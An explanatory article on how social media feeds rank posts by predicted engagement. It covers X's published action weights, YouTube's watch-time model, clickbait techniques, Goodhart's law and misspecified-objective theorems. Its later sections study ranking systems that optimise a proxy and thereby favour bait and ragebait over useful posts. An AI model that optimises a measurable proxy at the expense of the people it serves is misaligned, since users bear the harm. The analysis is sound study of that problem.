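# Clickbait and engagement ranking: why systems that maximise attention are indifferent to how they win it

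## How do feeds choose what to show, and what is clickbait?

A feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook, X, TikTok or YouTube. On the large platforms, software orders the list mostly by predicting how likely the person is to click on, watch, reply to or share each item. Clickbait is a headline, thumbnail or opening that attracts attention by promising more than the content delivers or by withholding what the content is about. Newspapers also used exaggerated headlines, as in the "yellow journalism" of the 1890s, but an editor chose the same headlines for all readers. A feed selects items for each person every time they open the app, based on their past activity.

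The industry calls this recorded behaviour engagement. It consists of clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A ranking system is software that scores candidate posts or videos for one user and orders them by score. In engagement ranking, the score is a weighted sum of predicted engagement.

### Why a feed has to select

Facebook ranks posts because most people have more content in their feed than they could browse in one session, according to *Ranking and Content*, Meta's public account of how it orders the feeds of more than 2 billion users. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The order of the feed largely determined which posts they saw.

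Showing the newest posts first is also a selection rule, though it ignores what the reader is likely to do. A user who reads for ten minutes at lunch sees whatever people posted just before lunch, and an account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times as much room as one that posts once.

The pool of posts a feed can choose from has also grown. Narayanan's essay describes three ways a post can reach people. In the subscription model, users see only posts from the accounts they follow. In the network model, those accounts can also share other people's posts, so a post can spread far beyond its author's followers. Twitter, now X, worked almost purely this way until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. In the algorithmic model, the system picks whatever it predicts the user will engage with from everything on the platform, regardless of whom the user follows. TikTok's For You page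 comes close to this model. Platforms mix the three, but over two decades they have moved from subscription towards the algorithm, and YouTube can now in principle recommend any video it holds.

### One request, from the tap to the feed

X has published enough of its code for an outsider to follow a single request to its For You feed, such as the one made when a person opens the app. The documentation for the May 2026 release describes the steps (X, 2026).

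The system first fetches the person's recent engagement history and the list of accounts they follow, then gathers candidate posts from two places. A store named Thunder holds recent posts from all users and supplies those from followed accounts. Another component, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. It turns the person's history into a long list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose lists best match the person's. It measures each match with a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The system then removes duplicates, posts past an age limit, the person's own posts, posts they have already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words.

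Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, takes in the person's history and the remaining posts and estimates fifteen probabilities for each post. Eleven are for actions such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching the video, lingering on the post or following its author. The other four are for rejections, which are marking the post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The system combines all fifteen into one score using a weighted sum, in which rejections count against the post. The transformer makes its predictions for each post independently of the other candidates, so forty posts that make the same joke can all score well.

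After scoring posts, the system lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person does not follow. It then sorts the list, keeps the top of it, and finally removes deleted posts, spam, gore and surplus branches of the same conversation. Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that without some limit on repeated authors, one or two favourite posters would dominate the feed. Variety also helps because the system may have guessed wrong about what the person wants at that moment.

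Facebook's process is similar. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model cuts the inventory to about 500 posts and heavier models score those. A final step is meant to balance the types of content so that, for example, several videos do not appear in a row. For the video tab, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, the first cut leaves about 1,000 videos and the top 200 receive a score. Users will not wait for the heavier models to score millions of items, so a fast, roughly accurate first cut lets those models run on only a few hundred.

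Most of what matters happens in the scoring. X states that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", so its model learns what is relevant from behaviour alone. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the prediction as based on what people with similar habits did when they saw similar posts. This is a weak guide to what any one person will do. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok they engage with only a little over 5%. Over millions of users, however, the predictions are accurate enough to identify which posts will spread.

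Outsiders cannot check that the code X publishes is the code X runs. Social Media Today reports that the company left various elements out of its 2023 release and never delivered the updates it promised at the time. The TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* says the August 2026 release is ten to fifteen times larger than the previous codebase and now includes the weights on the different signals. It also says that For You is the feed users see by default.

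### What attention is worth

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the scarcity of attention in a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes its best-known remark: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so the more of it there is, the harder its sources must compete. Simon thought designers were wrong to keep building systems that supplied more information, when people needed systems that filtered out what was unimportant. A ranked feed is this kind of filter, but advertisers pay for it.

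Most large platforms charge users little or nothing and sell advertisers the space between posts. This arrangement is the core of what writers since the 1990s have called the attention economy. The longer people stay logged in, the more advertisements they see. If a feed carries one advertisement after every five posts, a user who scrolls past fifty posts sees ten advertisements, while a user who stops after ten posts sees two. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson compares feeds to vehicles built for different purposes and argues that companies' business models drive algorithm designers' decisions, and that the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable one.

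Companies want revenue and contented users who come back next month, but those goals don't determine whether to put a cat video above a news report in one person's feed. Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that companies have no good way to measure how one small placement affects such distant goals, whereas engagement gives them feedback on every post. So they rank by engagement and expect revenue and contented users to follow.

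Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Suppose a parent wants a child to have clean teeth but cannot inspect for plaque every night, so the parent runs a timer and gives a sticker for each minute of brushing. Minutes are the proxy for clean teeth. They have also become the objective, the quantity the arrangement works to maximise. More minutes usually mean cleaner teeth, which is why the parent chose this proxy, but a child who stands with the brush resting in one cheek gets the same stickers as one who brushes.

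Engineers at the platforms know that engagement is only a proxy. Narayanan suspects that the code that calculates engagement may be a small fraction of the total, with many other considerations layered on top, but still regards it as the core logic.

### The curiosity gap, the false promise and engagement bait

People use the word clickbait for several techniques, and they work differently.

The term "curiosity gap" comes from an idea proposed in 1994 by the economist George Loewenstein, that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The gap feels like a deprivation, and people try to relieve it, somewhat as they do hunger. People must already know a little about a subject to feel such a gap. A headline such as "The surgeon looked at the X-ray and immediately called the police" gives readers enough information to open the gap but omits the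 fact that would close it. The article itself may be true, and even good.

Some clickbait states plainly what readers will get, but the promise is false. Readers who click on "This fruit reverses diabetes" find only a report of a small trial in mice. Similarly, a thumbnail can show a scene that never occurs in the video. Readers discover this only after their click has been recorded. Misleading thumbnails were one of the problems YouTube had while it ranked videos by clicks, before it changed its measure in 2012.

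Engagement bait is content made to provoke replies, shares or other actions that platforms count, and it doesn't need a link. A crude example is a post that says "Like if you agree". A cleverer one is a cooking video with an obvious mistake left in so that thousands of people will correct it. Ragebait gets replies by making people angry. Users often see all of the content at once, so the usual complaint about clickbait, that the article did not live up to its headline, does not apply.

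On X, such posts can also earn money, because the company shares revenue with some creators. In *X updates its engagement bait detection*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in July that X was using its Grok AI system to remove engagement-soliciting accounts from the revenue-sharing programme. Later that year, the commentator Mick read the public code for *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* and found labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to the code's description, predicted replies no longer count towards the ranking of a post with the reply label. The final switch for this is missing from the public code, so it may not be live, though Mick thinks it probably is.

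People disagree about where clickbait ends and a good headline begins, and about which of these techniques count as clickbait. Every headline leaves something out, and every editor wants people to read on. In 2014 Ben Smith, then editor-in-chief of BuzzFeed, argued that his site did not publish clickbait, which he defined as headlines that are dishonest about the article. He considered an eye-catching headline good if it delivered what it promised. That same year, Facebook defined clickbait as headlines that encourage people to click without telling them much about what they will see. If its story is true, the X-ray headline is clickbait only by Facebook's definition, while the diabetes headline is clickbait by Smith's and arguably not by Facebook's.

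Dictionary definitions of clickbait are also hard to apply because they include the worth of the content, which depends on the reader. An article that disappoints someone who has followed a court case for weeks may satisfy someone who has never heard of it. Any figure for how much clickbait a feed contains therefore depends on the definition used, and two careful counts of the same feed can differ.

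### Amplified compared with what?

"Amplification" means the extra exposure that a ranking gives to content relative to a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed, and the word is meaningless without one. Suppose a person with 1,000 followers writes a post, and a ranked feed shows it to 900 people. In a newest-first feed made up only of followed accounts, 300 people would have scrolled far enough to see it, so the ranking has tripled its audience. In a newest-first feed with reposts, it would have reached 1,800 people, so the same ranking has halved its audience. Either alternative could be called a "chronological feed", although Narayanan observes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people usually mean the one with reposts. A third possible baseline is a random draw from everything on the platform, against which almost any post that reaches a noticeable audience counts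 as amplified.

No ranking can be neutral. AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* says that recommendation algorithms inevitably amplify some speech and suppress other speech. This follows from the scarcity Simon described, because giving one post a place near the top of the feed denies that place to another.

The code alone isn't enough to work out how much a feed amplifies a post, either. In 2023 Twitter's formula multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by between two and four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warns against concluding that those posts reached two to four times as many people. A higher score changes who sees a post early on, and their reactions change its later scores, so the final gain could be less than twofold or more than fourfold. Narayanan's earlier essay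 for the institute includes a simulation of a platform demoting a post. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% barely changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced it to a tenth. The exact numbers aren't meaningful because the model is simplified, but the simulation shows why a small adjustment to a ranking can have a large effect or almost none.

A click, a reply or a minute of viewing shows that a post held someone's attention. Careful explanations hold people's attention, but so do insults and headlines that turn out to be false. If a ranking scores only attention, how does that affect the quality of what people see and the harm it may do them?

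## How are predicted clicks and minutes turned into a ranking?

The weighted sum at the core of engagement ranking fits on one line:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

Each P is the predicted probability that a particular person will take an action, such as liking or replying, if the post appears in their feed. Each w is a weight, a fixed number that sets how much the action counts. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and the predicted chance of a like is 10%, likes add 0.05 to the post's score. Actions that signal rejection, such as reporting a post, have negative weights. For viewing time, the system multiplies the weight by a predicted number of seconds instead of a probability.

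A model trained on records of what people did estimates the probabilities, and the company chooses the weights. The company can learn from the records how often people reply, but not whether a reply should count for as much as five likes or fifty. Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of the posts, since doubling every weight doubles every score.

### How a model learns a probability

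Each time a platform shows someone a post, it can record the information it had beforehand, such as the person's history and the post's author, and what the person then did. These records are the training examples. For predicting replies, each example is labelled 1 if the person replied and 0 if they did not.

During training, the model predicts a probability for each record and receives a penalty that depends on how far off it was. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If it predicted a 2% chance of a reply and the person replied, the penalty is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. If it had predicted 20%, the penalty would be about 1.6. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this over a huge number of records. If people reply in 3 of every 100 cases of a certain kind, predicting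 3% gives the lowest average penalty, so the model's predictions for those cases move towards that frequency.

Engineers used to choose the model's inputs by writing "features", numbers such as how many of an author's posts the reader liked last month. *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*, from the newsletter Hello AI, counts hundreds of these hand-made features in the system Twitter published in 2023. X's current model doesn't use them.

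### YouTube's 2016 system

A score can also consist of a single prediction. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system in which one neural network picked candidate videos and another ranked them by estimating how long a person would watch each one if YouTube offered it. The estimate counted the many cases without a click as zero watch time.

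The engineers got this estimate from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It computes a number z from the inputs and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, which here equals e^z. In a model trained on clicks in the ordinary way, the odds for a video approach the number of times people clicked on it divided by the number of times they saw it without clicking.

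According to the blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, YouTube weighted each training example with a click by its watch time in seconds and gave each example without a click a weight of 1. A click followed by 300 seconds of viewing therefore counted as much in training as 300 clicks followed by one second each. With these weights, the odds the model learns approach the total watch time divided by the number of showings without a click.

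Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for 300 seconds each. The odds are the 6,000 seconds watched divided by the 980 showings without a click, or about 6.12. The true average is 6,000/1,000, or 6 seconds per showing. The two are close because clicks are rare. The odds equal the expected watch time divided by (1 − the click rate), so they overstate it by about 2% here but would double it if half of all viewers clicked. To rank videos, the system only has to compute e^z for each one and sort by the result.

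Suppose a second video gets 50 clicks from 1,000 showings, and people leave after 30 seconds. Its click rate is higher than the first video's (5% against 2%), but its total watch time is only 1,500 seconds. That gives odds of 1.58, so the 2016 system would rank it well below the first.

YouTube no longer describes its ranking in terms of one quantity. According to *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?* (2026), a page by OutlierKit, which sells tools to video creators, YouTube said in September 2026 that it considers click-through rate, watch time, likes, dislikes, comments and viewer surveys together, and weighs them differently for each person and device. The page gives no figures for the weights.

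### X's code from 2023 to 2026

X is the only large platform whose weights outsiders can examine in any detail. In 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the weights in an accompanying text file. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, relays the finding that a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author then answered as 75. Reporting a post had a weight of about −369, according to Hello AI.

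These numbers have since changed. Twitter had already revised the file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay appeared, and the web page *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives replies a weight of 13.5, half the original figure.

On January 10, 2026, Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish its new algorithm within a week and again every four weeks. X released the code on January 20, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new system used a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said the release didn't give them the kind of transparency they needed to understand how X works. Another release in May still left out the numerical weights.

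X's May release still ranks posts with a weighted sum, which covers 22 actions. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found the sum in the code after assuming it had been removed. X's documentation credits the transformer with "all the heavy lifting", and machine learning has taken over the choice of inputs, but engineers at X still set the weight of each action.

X published its working weights on August 13, 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"; Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian technology news site SecurityLab, lists most of them. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the weight for viewing time.

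| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting the post, or sending it in a direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
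| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The model also predicts whether the person will linger on the post at all, but JOPR found that this yes-or-no prediction has a weight of 0, so only the predicted length of the stay counts.

### Probabilities for one viewer, not counts

Antipov reports that the weights multiply the predicted probability that a specific viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. If the model predicts a 2% chance that the next viewer will like a post, the like term adds 0.01, even if the post already has 50,000 likes. Soon after the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day.

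The weight on reports is so large because reports are so rare. X says that the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If it is exactly a thousand times lower for some post, the report term, with its weight of −234, subtracts 0.234 × P(like). That is less than half of the 0.5 × P(like) that the like term adds. Rarity also helps to explain the weight of 20 on copying a link. According to a comment JOPR found in the code, the weights take account of how common each action is.

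Past reactions matter indirectly, because the model learns from them. According to Antipov, a reaction mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave similarly. X also says a negative reaction affects ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and mass-reports the post should therefore have much less effect. JOPR cautions that coordinated reports could still affect moderation or other systems outside the formula.

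### Adjustments after the sum

X changes the scores in several ways before it sorts the posts. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the system converts the score to a value just above zero, which puts the post below every post with a positive total. When several posts come from one author, the highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5% and the one after that about 44%, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the person doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. JOPR found that the same reduction applies to replies and reposts from followed accounts, so only original posts from those accounts avoid it.

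To help small accounts, the system can lift a post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if it is less than a day old, has had fewer than 1,000 views, and comes from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. A further step accepts a slightly lower total score to avoid showing similar posts together. According to JOPR, the system then selects 50 posts and displays 35, keeping the rest as spares in case the final safety checks remove some.

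Those checks work separately from the score. X attaches labels to posts for spam, malicious links, graphic violence, hateful content, impersonation and other problems. Some labels stop the system from recommending a post to strangers but leave it visible to the author's followers. A spammy post can therefore have a high engagement score and still not appear.

X has also kept changing the weights. In a December 2026 thread based on the public code, Mick puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of a click at 0.274. The weight of "Not interested" fell from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December, while the weight of a report stayed at −234. Mick also found a term for finishing a video, with a weight of zero.

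Replies count for much less relative to likes than they used to. In the first weights published in 2023, a reply was worth 54 likes. In August 2026 it was worth 10, and by December about 7 if the basic reply weight was still 5. The comparison is rough because the 2023 formula gave separate credit for replies that the author answered.

Viewing time may become more important in X's ranking. In October, Musk described new models that should better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X had not explained how much these predictions would count compared with the existing ones.

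### Two posts in one feed

Suppose the model scores two posts about a new tax rule for the same person. One carefully explains who will pay more, and the other calls anyone who supports the rule an idiot. The model predicts that the person is more likely to like the careful post and to spend longer reading it, but six times as likely to reply to the provocative one. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are those reported in August. The example omits the other actions for simplicity.

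| Action | Weight | Careful post: prediction | Careful post: points | Provocative post: prediction | Provocative post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 20 seconds | 0.080 | 12 seconds | 0.048 |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% | −0.047 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.133** | | **0.246** |

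The provocative post wins easily, even though the person is less likely to like it, would spend less time on it, and is two and a half times as likely to report it. Replies alone add 0.300 points to its score, more than all the positive terms of the careful post combined. With December's weight for likes and the other weights unchanged, the provocative post would still win, by 0.252 to 0.154.

Reports alone would reverse the order only if the probability of a report on the provocative post roughly doubled, to about 0.1%. That is just one report per thousand viewers, but reports are very rare, and many people who dislike an insult won't report it.

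The milder rejections can change the ranking sooner. At a weight of −43.2, the careful post would rank higher if the person were about 0.26 percentage points more likely to mark the provocative post "not interested", say 0.36% against 0.10%. The negative terms mainly allow X's formula to push down a post that draws many replies if the model also predicts that enough people will reject it. A formula with only positive terms would treat every strong reaction as a success. How well this works depends on whether people use those buttons and whether the model can predict such rare events accurately.

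The ranking also depends on who wrote the posts. If the provocative post comes from a stranger and the careful one from an account the person follows, the stranger's post keeps 75% of its score, or 0.185, and still ranks first. But if the person and whoever wrote the careful post follow each other, and the post is an original one, X adds 15 to the reply weight, making it 20. The careful post's 1% chance of a reply is then worth 0.20 points instead of 0.05, which raises its score to 0.283 and puts it first.

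X introduced this bonus partly to deal with ragebait. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing ragebait, because when they replied angrily, the system showed them more of it. Responding to an audit that compared X's feed with its users' stated values, Bier said the bonus had cut ragebait by an "order of magnitude", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). In the quoted statement, he didn't explain how X measured this. He also called the bonus a "15x boost", but in the code JOPR read, it adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the reply term four times as large.

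The example suggests how the bonus could work, since it lifts ordinary posts by friends above provocations by strangers. But a friend's provocation can still outrank a friend's ordinary post. If the author of the insulting post were also a mutual follower, the post would score 1.146, about four times as much as the careful one.

### What the formula leaves out

The table has no weight for accuracy, usefulness or regret. If the careful post got the tax thresholds wrong and nobody noticed, its predictions and score would stay the same. Someone who reads the explanation, understands the rule and files the right form next month has contributed 20 seconds of viewing, worth 0.08 points. Someone who spends ten minutes arguing under the insulting post, and regrets it that evening, has still supplied the reply that the model predicted.

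Some terms in the sum are related to a post's usefulness and accuracy, because people may copy the link to a useful post more often or mark a misleading one "not interested". But these qualities affect the sum only to the extent that they change what people do in the app, and a reply that thanks the author adds as much to it as one that insults them.

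## Why is an engagement ranker indifferent to how attention is won?

Suppose a ranking system scores two posts about a new vaccine for the same reader. One is a doctor's accurate summary and the other is a fabrication. For both posts, the model predicts the same viewing time and the same chance of a like, a reply, a report and every other action. The posts get equal scores, because each score is a weighted sum of these predictions and the weights are the same for both. If the predictions stayed the same, the scores would also be equal if one post were kind and the other cruel, or if the reader would later be grateful for one and regret the other.

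Engagement ranking is indifferent in exactly this sense. For a given set of predictions, nothing else about a post can change its engagement score. A property with no weight of its own, such as accuracy, affects the score only by changing what the model expects people to do:

change in score = w₁ × change in P(action 1) + … + wₙ × change in P(action n)

Suppose a publisher rewrites an accurate headline so that it exaggerates. The predicted chance of a click rises from 5% to 9%, the chance of a like falls from 3% to 2%, and the chance that the reader marks the post "not interested" rises from 0.02% to 0.03%. With the weights X published in August 2026, the extra clicks add 0.016 points to the post's score, the lost likes subtract 0.005, and the extra "not interested" marks subtract about 0.004, for a net gain of about 0.007. If the same misleading headline had instead raised the chance of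 "not interested" to 0.06%, those marks would have subtracted about 0.017 points, and the post would have lost 0.006 overall.

The argument applies only to the engagement score. Ranking functions also contain hundreds of other adjustments, such as penalties for posts that a classifier judges to be spam or misinformation, according to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), an essay from the Integrity Institute, an organisation for platform safety workers. A platform that subtracts points for predicted falsehood is not indifferent to falsehood, at least to that extent.

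### Indifference is neither malice nor ignorance

A ranker designed to deceive people would have a positive weight on deception. It would put the fabricated vaccine post above the accurate one when both were predicted to get equal engagement, and even when the fabricated post was predicted to get somewhat less. An engagement ranker does neither. *If We Succeed* (2022), computer scientist Stuart Russell's essay on the long-term risks of AI, argues more generally that a highly competent machine can cause a catastrophe by pursuing an objective that people have specified badly, even if it develops no goals of its own.

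The model may also be good at detecting deception. If headlines that withhold the key fact get more clicks, training will tend to make the model sensitive to the features that distinguish them. It could then detect misleading headlines more reliably than most readers do, but the system would use this ability only to predict clicks, which would help it find the readers most likely to fall for each headline.

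*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task it approximates. This seems too strong for feeds. A model may well hold information that separates an informative post from a merely clickable one, but under an engagement score that information is useful only for prediction.

More accurate predictions don't solve the problem. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that accurate predictions about individuals can still produce bad outcomes for society, because the systems optimise predictable behaviour rather than the goals the predictions are supposed to serve.

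### When the ranking helps and when it harms

Whether an engagement ranker's indifference to a property harms users depends on how that property is related to engagement. For example, the ranker ignores the day of the week a video was filmed, and this harms nobody. A small model can show this dependence.

Let V be a post's substance and B its bait, both measured relative to the average post. Both attract attention, so engagement is E = V + B. Substance benefits the reader and bait costs the reader something, so the benefit is V − B. Assume that V and B are independent of each other and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Among posts with engagement E, the average benefit is then

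E × (var V − var B) / (var V + var B)

Here "var" is the variance, a measure of spread equal to the square of the standard deviation. The formula comes from dividing E between substance and bait in proportion to their variances. The benefit is the average substance of these posts, E × var V / (var V + var B), minus their average bait, E × var B / (var V + var B).

In the table, the standard deviation of V is fixed at 1 and that of B varies. Randomly chosen posts have an average benefit of zero.

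| Standard deviation of bait | Factor multiplying E | Average benefit, top 10% by engagement | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.6 | +1.18 | +1.79 | +2.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −2.35 | −3.58 | −4.52 |

The same ranker produces all three rows. When substance varies more than bait, ranking by engagement gives readers better posts than a random draw would, and stricter selection improves them further, but when bait varies more, stricter selection makes the posts worse. This matters because feeds have become much more selective as they have moved from showing posts by followed accounts to choosing from everything on the platform.

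If a system could rank posts by benefit directly, its top 1% would have an average benefit of 2.98. Even in the top row, engagement ranking achieves only 60% of that.

The ranking depends less on how much bait posts contain than on how much the amount differs between them. If every headline exaggerated to the same degree, the order would be the same as if none did. These differences can also change over time, since creators respond to what ranks well.

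In this model, a bait detector could also correct the score. If the platform could measure B, it could subtract 2B from the score, V + B, leaving the benefit, V − B. But engineers would have to add that penalty themselves, because training the ranker to predict engagement wouldn't produce it.

Real posts won't fit these assumptions exactly. Substance and bait may be correlated, and a unit of bait may harm readers less than a unit of substance helps them. If it did half as much harm as a unit of substance does good, engagement ranking would become harmful once bait's standard deviation passed about 1.4 instead of 1. We can't tell from the model which row describes a particular feed, because that depends on the feed's posts and readers.

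### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the recommendation systems of large internet platforms as a large-scale example.

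*Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of AI agents, describes four ways a measure can fail, which the researchers Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. In the "regressional" kind, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so a high score partly reflects something else. A basketball team that chose players by height alone would have this problem. The ranker in the V and B model has it too, but there the "something else" is itself harmful.

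In a "causal" failure, the measure and the goal tend to occur together, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. For example, people may reply to posts they enjoy, but asking them to reply won't make a post more enjoyable. In an "adversarial" failure, other people exploit the measure, as the makers of engagement bait do. In an "extremal" failure, strong selection on the measure reaches unusual cases where it no longer correlates with the goal.

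Extremal failures are easy to miss. Suppose that substance still has a standard deviation of 1, and that one post in 1,000 is a hoax with a bait value of 6 while the rest contain no bait. The overall correlation between engagement and benefit is 0.93, so anyone who tested engagement on a random sample would conclude that it was an excellent proxy for benefit. In a pool of 10,000 posts, the 1,000 with the highest engagement have an average benefit of about 1.7, and the top 100 average about 1.8. But the top ten are almost all hoaxes, and their average benefit is close to −6.

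El-Mhamdi and Hoang model the measure as the goal plus an error and prove how the correlation between measure and goal changes among the top-scoring items as selection becomes stricter. If the error is independent of the goal and both are normal, the correlation fades extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough, as in a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation can turn negative. With such errors, even when the overall correlation is 0.9, selecting less than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. To select the top 1% safely, the overall correlation would have to be about 0.99995. A feed that shows 50 posts from a pool of 10,000 is stricter still, since it selects the top 0.5%.

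In the V and B model, engagement ranking can harm readers even though V and B are both normally distributed, because the error is not independent of the goal. Engagement exceeds benefit by 2B, which is the error, and bait also lowers the benefit, which is the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for such dependence, and their formula for the normal case gives the same factor as the one above. They state it for cases where the goal varies more than the error, which here means that var V is more than three times var B. Only the top row of the table meets that condition. In that row, Goodhart's law is what they call "benign", meaning that the measure becomes less informative among the highest scorers but the goal keeps rising.

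### Objectives that leave something out

Russell has often cited social media content selection as an example of a badly specified objective, and has argued that such systems may also change their users. On the wider problem, Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that this isn't obviously true if the objective only needs its variables to take ordinary, plausible values. The Tuesday example also shows that an objective can leave out a variable without the system pushing it in any direction. The danger is greater when a neglected variable competes with a variable in the objective for something scarce.

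In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about this kind of competition. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but a resource limit prevents all of them from being high at once. The machine's objective includes some of these attributes but leaves out at least one.

If the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute left out of its score ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still improve its score by lowering one of these attributes a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts.

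One of their examples is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the feed begins with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the objective counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the system raises these two at the expense of the others, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 for each attribute it counts and zero for the others. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

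This happens even though the example involves no clickbait and people value both revenue and the quality of engagement. The loss occurs because the system keeps increasing what it measures after further increases do more harm than good.

The theorem's strongest conclusion is that optimising any fixed, incomplete objective can eventually make people worse off without limit. The two main conditions are that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough and, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The theorem also assumes that the machine keeps going until it has improved its objective as far as possible.

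Feeds fit only part of this description. Attention and screen space are limited, so content competes for them. But a feed can show only posts that exist, and companies revise their objectives, as X has done by repeatedly changing its ranking weights. The theorem is therefore a poor basis for predicting unlimited harm from a feed. It does show that early gains from optimising an incomplete objective are not good evidence that optimising it harder will keep helping.

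Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the system to keep the omitted attributes at their current levels, so that improvements in its score are real improvements, but someone has to know what those attributes are. The second is for people to keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most to them at the time, while the system changes things slowly enough for them to react. This second remedy works only if the system never reduces an attribute such as diversity without increasing something its objective measures. Without that assumption, the safest policy in their model is to switch the system off immediately.

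### A loss without deception

Engagement ranking can serve people badly even when they always choose what is best for them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a platform that shows a person two items at each visit. The person picks the better one or leaves without choosing either. Popular items have an average value of 1 for everyone. Niche items are extremely valuable to a few people and have an average value of −1 for everyone else, so they average zero across all users. Engagement is the number of visits on which people choose something, with later visits counting for less.

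If the people who love niche items are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by always showing two popular items, so it never identifies those people. The policy used for comparison starts by showing one popular and one niche item, then drops the niche item if the person's choices suggest a lack of interest.

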